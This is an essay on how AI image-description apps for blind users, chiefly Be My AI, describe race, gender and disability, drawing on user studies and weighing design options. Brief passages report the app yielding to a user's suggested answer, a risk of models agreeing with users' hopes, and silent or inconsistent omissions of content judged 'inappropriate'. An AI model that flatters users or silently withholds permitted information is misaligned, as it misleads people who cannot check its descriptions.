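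Nine participants discussed how the app described family, friends and people in social media posts. It stated people's gender, estimated their age (for example, "late twenties or early thirties"), described their hair and sometimes gave an ethnicity. This default matched what one woman with low vision wanted. She enjoyed hearing that a friend was East Asian, pointed out that blind people don't always know this, and said "I'd like access to it".

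Eight of the nine, including this woman, also had trouble with the accuracy or sensitivity of such descriptions. One bad description was enough for a participant to be counted, so this isn't an error rate. Three reported inaccuracies about gender. In one case, the app mistook a hidden ponytail for short-cropped hair and got the person's gender wrong. In another, a participant sent a picture of a woman with short hair, and the app "just said a person".

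*Beyond Visual Perception* counts the second case, in which the app called a woman "a person", as an inaccuracy, and suggests that the app uses neutral words when someone doesn't fit gender norms. The description was true, though, and the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago's rules would have required the same word from a writer who couldn't verify the woman's gender. The participant evidently wanted to hear "woman", so the default didn't meet her needs, even though it was consistent with a rule that many describers would defend.

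Two participants complained about how the app described age. It overestimated the age of one woman's daughter by a year, which a sighted stranger could easily do too. The other objected when it called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead. Her wording replaces the guess about age with a visible feature but keeps the guess about gender, so she wasn't asking the app to avoid every inference.

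The woman who liked hearing "East Asian" also wanted the app to "editorialize" less. She gave the example of a cat described as peaceful and happy, and said she might want only the facts. She apparently regarded a friend's ethnicity as a fact and a cat's mood as an opinion. Many users probably make the same distinction, although sighted annotators often disagree about race.

In *Beyond Visual Perception*, seven participants often wanted to know more about people's expressions, clothing or actions than the first description told them, and used follow-up questions to find out. The paper doesn't list race or gender among the subjects of their questions. The app may already have described these traits, or the participants may not have cared about them, but we can't tell which from the interviews.

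### Mistakes that users can't check

Blind people have developed many ways of checking AI descriptions, but few of them work for a stranger's appearance. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023 about how they check AI. All of them used Seeing AI and seven used Be My AI. One participant could tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking the can, and another recognised a lavender shirt by its material after Seeing AI called it light blue. Others asked a sighted person or tried a second app, though one participant got "clock" from one app and "hat" from the other.

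Participants in these interviews caught the mistakes about people because they already knew the answer. One had a shirt picturing an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian culture, wearing a crown, and Seeing AI described the woman as an animal. Another sent Be My AI a photo of themselves on a nature trail, and it called their white cane a "hiking pole". When they asked whether it was a hiking pole or a white cane, the app repeated its mistake, so a listener who didn't know them would have pictured a sighted hiker.

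A model can also change its answer too readily when a user questions it. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people learned techniques for steering Be My AI, then used it in daily life for ten days. When the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one participant asked whether it was actually $69.99, and the app corrected itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether the correction came from rechecking the image or from his suggestion. A user who asks "Are you sure she's a woman?" therefore learns little, whether the app keeps its description or changes it.

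In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an app on GPT-4o and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks each. Participants submitted 551 diary entries. About 92% of the app's opening descriptions, which the researchers limited to one sentence, contained nothing invented. The app did worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer 10.8%. These questions covered all kinds of subjects, so the rates don't show how often the app was wrong about people.

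On average, participants still rated their trust in the app 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction 4.13. People who gave low trust ratings had typically discovered an error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. A user who never learns that the app wrongly called someone a woman has no reason to lower their rating, so high satisfaction is weak evidence that an app describes people well.

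### When the app holds back

Blind users objected strongly when OpenAI's system blurred faces during the 2023 test of Be My AI. Be My Eyes acknowledged that the lack of facial descriptions was "frustrating and disappointing" for them. David Redmond, writing the same week, described the arguments in Facebook groups as "at boiling point". He thought some of the reaction became irrational, though he didn't call the anger unjustified. Blurring also removed smiles and hairstyles, so the protest is good evidence that some blind people want faces described, but not that they want race or gender in particular.

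Other users accepted limits more calmly. On AppleVis (2023), a site for blind users of Apple products, people discussed the app's messages about offensive content. One thought the companies were probably risk-averse, but preferred to focus on how much things had improved rather than on "the edge case I wish it covered". The instructions published in 2025 allow adult content, so Be My Eyes may have since relaxed this restriction.

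Omissions are harder to accept when the model doesn't disclose them, because the user may not notice them. One participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that Be My AI had left out things as "inappropriate". He wanted it to describe everything visible "as objectively and neutrally as possible", and began asking for details one at a time so he wouldn't have to rely on the app's selection.

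Apps can also apply restrictions inconsistently. In the diary study, the app refused to identify names or addresses in some participants' letters, but read out salary information and medical labels with full names for others. If a model were as inconsistent in answering questions about people, a user might assume after one refusal that it never states skin tone, and not ask again.

### Defaults and wishes compared

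The table compares evidence on what models do with evidence on what blind people want, including findings from the audits and interviews discussed earlier.

| Trait and behaviour | What models do by default | What blind people want |
|---|---|---|
| Race: state | Be My AI has called someone "East Asian"; no rates | Wanted in some settings; some people dislike routine mention |
| Race: hedge | No figures | No direct evidence |
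| Race: omit | GPT-4o's most distinctive words for Asian and Black people included no racial terms; no rates | Some welcome less emphasis on race; others feel excluded from what sighted people know |
| Race: refuse | Two small models refused most often for Asian people; no figures for the strongest models | No direct evidence |
| Gender: state | Two of three tools called a non-binary person a woman; no rates | Wanted in all five scenarios in one study; mistakes hurt many non-binary and transgender people |
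| Gender: hedge | No figures | No direct evidence |
| Gender: omit | Be My AI and Gemini have each written "person"; no rates | One Be My AI user felt that information was missing; most people in another study wanted strangers to describe them without labels |
| Gender: refuse | No figures | No direct evidence |
| Disability: state | Be My AI called a white cane a hiking pole; no rates for visible aids | Little evidence, though some want visible aids mentioned |
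| Disability: hedge | No figures | No direct evidence |
| Disability: omit | No figures for visible aids | One blind consultant objects when describers leave out a wheelchair because the subject is difficult |
| Disability: refuse | GPT-4o often refused when the request suggested a disability; no figures for plain requests | No direct evidence |

Model defaults come closest to what blind users ask for on gender, which models often state and users often want to know. But users who want to know a person's gender haven't asked for a guess stated as fact, and nobody seems to have tested whether blind users would prefer "appears to be a woman" to "a woman".

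Stangl and colleagues found that people's wishes about race descriptions vary by website, and Bennett and colleagues found that they vary by situation, so no fixed default can match them all. Because both studies came out before VLM apps were available, the table partly compares what people hoped for or feared in 2020 and 2021 with what models wrote years later.

### A short description, with traits on request

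An app could first describe the action and setting, then give race, gender or disability only when the user asks. Blind users have good reason to want shorter descriptions. In the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, the median word count per everyday conversation was ten for participants' questions and 160 for the app's replies. Across all 418 conversations, the replies were more than ten times as long as the questions. Participants wanted an overview first and details afterwards.

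Leaving out traits wouldn't save much time, though. When participants asked nothing after the first description, the app's text averaged about 85 words. Replacing "a person" with "a Black woman with a white cane" adds five words, or about 6%. A company that wants shorter descriptions could save more by leaving out details about furniture. The better reason to wait for a question is Sophie's worry about emphasis, since a listener who asks about race has already decided that it matters.

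Asking can also be awkward or tedious. Participants in the diary study were less likely to start a conversation in public, partly because they didn't want others to hear them. A blind person at a bus stop would probably be even less willing to ask a phone aloud about the race of the woman beside them. One participant, whose app gave only a sentence at first, wrote that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth".

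Users also need to know what they can ask for. A woman in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues kept missing sections of a long restaurant menu, and suggested that the app list the sections and let her choose. For images of people, the app could offer a button labelled "More about this person", with choices such as clothing, skin tone and apparent gender. The user could ask without speaking, and would know that the first description had left something out.

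The person photographed benefits because the app doesn't label them every time someone takes a picture. But if the user asks about gender and the model gets it wrong, the person photographed is still misgendered. The diary study's error rate for follow-up questions is a reason for concern, although many of those questions were about small print and may have been harder to answer.

### A saved preference

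Users could also choose once what the app should say about people. Several participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues wanted Be My AI to remember things between conversations, which it did not do at the time. One often photographed meat and wanted to have to ask about marbling and colour only once. Another, who had lost his sight later in life, wanted to hear the exact shade of a garment, while a woman blind from birth preferred broad colours. Preferences about skin tone might differ in the same way, since "medium-dark brown with warm undertones" could be useful to him but mean very little to her.

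A saved preference is fairer in one respect: if users choose whether to hear about race before the app processes a picture, the model is less likely to mention it for some people and not for others. The developer would still have to check that the setting works equally well for everyone, including people whose race the model recognises less reliably.

A single setting can't suit users whose preferences change with the situation. One participant thought even an AI that had learned his preferences would probably "need some adjustment in different scenarios". Separate settings for news, social media and the phone's camera would help, if the app can tell where a picture came from. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also recommend controls that let users match an app's behaviour to the type of task.

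Many people would never change the setting, so the company's default would still matter. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues taught participants ways to steer the app, but participants still mostly asked it questions, partly because the techniques didn't always feel intuitive. One woman liked being able to ask for less detail when she tried it in the lab, but never did so in her diary entries. Asking each new user a few questions at the start would reach more people than a menu they have to find.

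People in a photo have no control over the settings a blind user chooses for describing them. This is easier to defend while the descriptions stay private, but users may publish them. Two participants in *Beyond Visual Perception* used follow-up questions to edit descriptions for their own social media posts. If one of them had set the app to state apparent gender, the model's guess about a friend could end up in a caption that the friend's employer can read. When a user asks for alt text, the app should therefore ignore that setting, describe only visible features and suggest asking the friend how they want to be described.

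A remembered preference could also benefit the person photographed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues propose letting users label household items once so that an app recognises them afterwards. A user could similarly record that a friend is non-binary, but the app would then need face recognition, with all its problems. Telling the model who is in a particular picture is safer. One participant did this for herself, writing that she was the woman in the striped dress "holding a white cane", before checking how her earrings and shoes looked.

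### Giving the visible basis

An app that guesses could also give its reason, as in "probably a woman, judging by the earrings". If Be My AI had mentioned short hair when it misgendered the person with the ponytail, a listener who knew about the ponytail could have spotted the mistake, and one who had never met the person would at least have known how weak the evidence was.

When a description is uncertain, giving the reason is more useful than giving a percentage. Alharbi and colleagues found that participants disagreed about confidence ratings. An app had called one participant's cat a rattlesnake, and that participant would have liked to hear "10% rattlesnake". Another wanted words such as "possible" and "less certain". A third thought the ratings unreliable because they would be based on the software's own measurements. With only a percentage, the listener also can't know whether the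 doubt comes from a blurred picture or from the fact that a face doesn't show how someone identifies.

One participant said that AI consistently gets certain things wrong about people of different races, and that they didn't care why: "Fix it. Make it better." This is a fair objection to a company that adds a warning instead of improving its model. It applies less to gender identity, because improving the model won't make gender identity visible in an image.

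Giving reasons would annoy users who already find descriptions too long, so the app should give one only when it guesses something about a person or when the user asks. Developers should also check that the stated reason is what the guess was based on. A model may base its guess on the whole picture and then mention earrings because people expect that reason. Researchers could test this by editing out the earrings and seeing whether the guess changes.

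Adding "judging by the earrings" may be better for the person photographed than calling them a woman outright, but it also repeats the stereotype that earrings indicate a woman. The app can avoid this by describing the earrings, suit and cropped hair without guessing the person's gender.

### Passing the question to a sighted person

*Beyond Visual Perception* proposes that the app learn to recognise questions about identity that it can't answer reliably and send them to a remote sighted assistant. The user would get an answer instead of a refusal, and the model could learn from the assistants' answers. The researchers expect human assistants to do better than the model because they understand context and culture.

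They didn't test this, and the advantage is doubtful when the photograph shows a stranger. The assistant sees the same picture as the model and usually knows nothing more about the person in it. In Girrbach and colleagues' study of web images, two human annotators agreed with each other about race only slightly more than they agreed with the software. A model trained on assistants' answers could also learn to mention race for some people more than others, as the assistants tend to do.

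A human assistant can still ask the blind user where the photo was taken and what they already know, and can read a name badge or caption that the model overlooked. But the user has to wait, and another stranger sees the photo. The app should get the user's permission before sending it, especially if it shows someone's children or the inside of their home.

### Asking why the user wants to know

Knowing the user's purpose would help a model judge which details matter, something the other designs handle poorly. During the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, Be My AI didn't let people send a question with the first photo, and six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. In a University of Maryland article, Robinson (2026) quotes Yuehan Qiao, one of the researchers, as saying that blind users still have to "do much of the work" of figuring out what is relevant.

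Eight participants liked telling the app their goal. One said it could "narrow the lane dramatically", and found that the app applied his goal to later photos without being reminded. Another was reluctant at first because she didn't think the app needed to know why she was asking about sodium, but she later named it as one of her favourite techniques.

If the student asks "Has the session started?" about the conference photograph, she needs only one sentence about the lectern. The speaker's race and disability matter if she asks "Is there anyone like me at this conference?", but she would also have to tell the app that she is Black and blind. Some people will prefer not to share that. The question about purpose should therefore be optional, and the student should be able to ask about skin tone without explaining why.

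An app that required a good reason would also do little to protect the speaker, because anyone can invent one. Asking for a reason could make descriptions less accurate too. If the student says she hopes to find other Black women, a model that tends to agree with its users may be more likely to call an ambiguous person a Black woman. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model describe the picture before it receives the student's goal, then using the goal only to choose which details she hears first.
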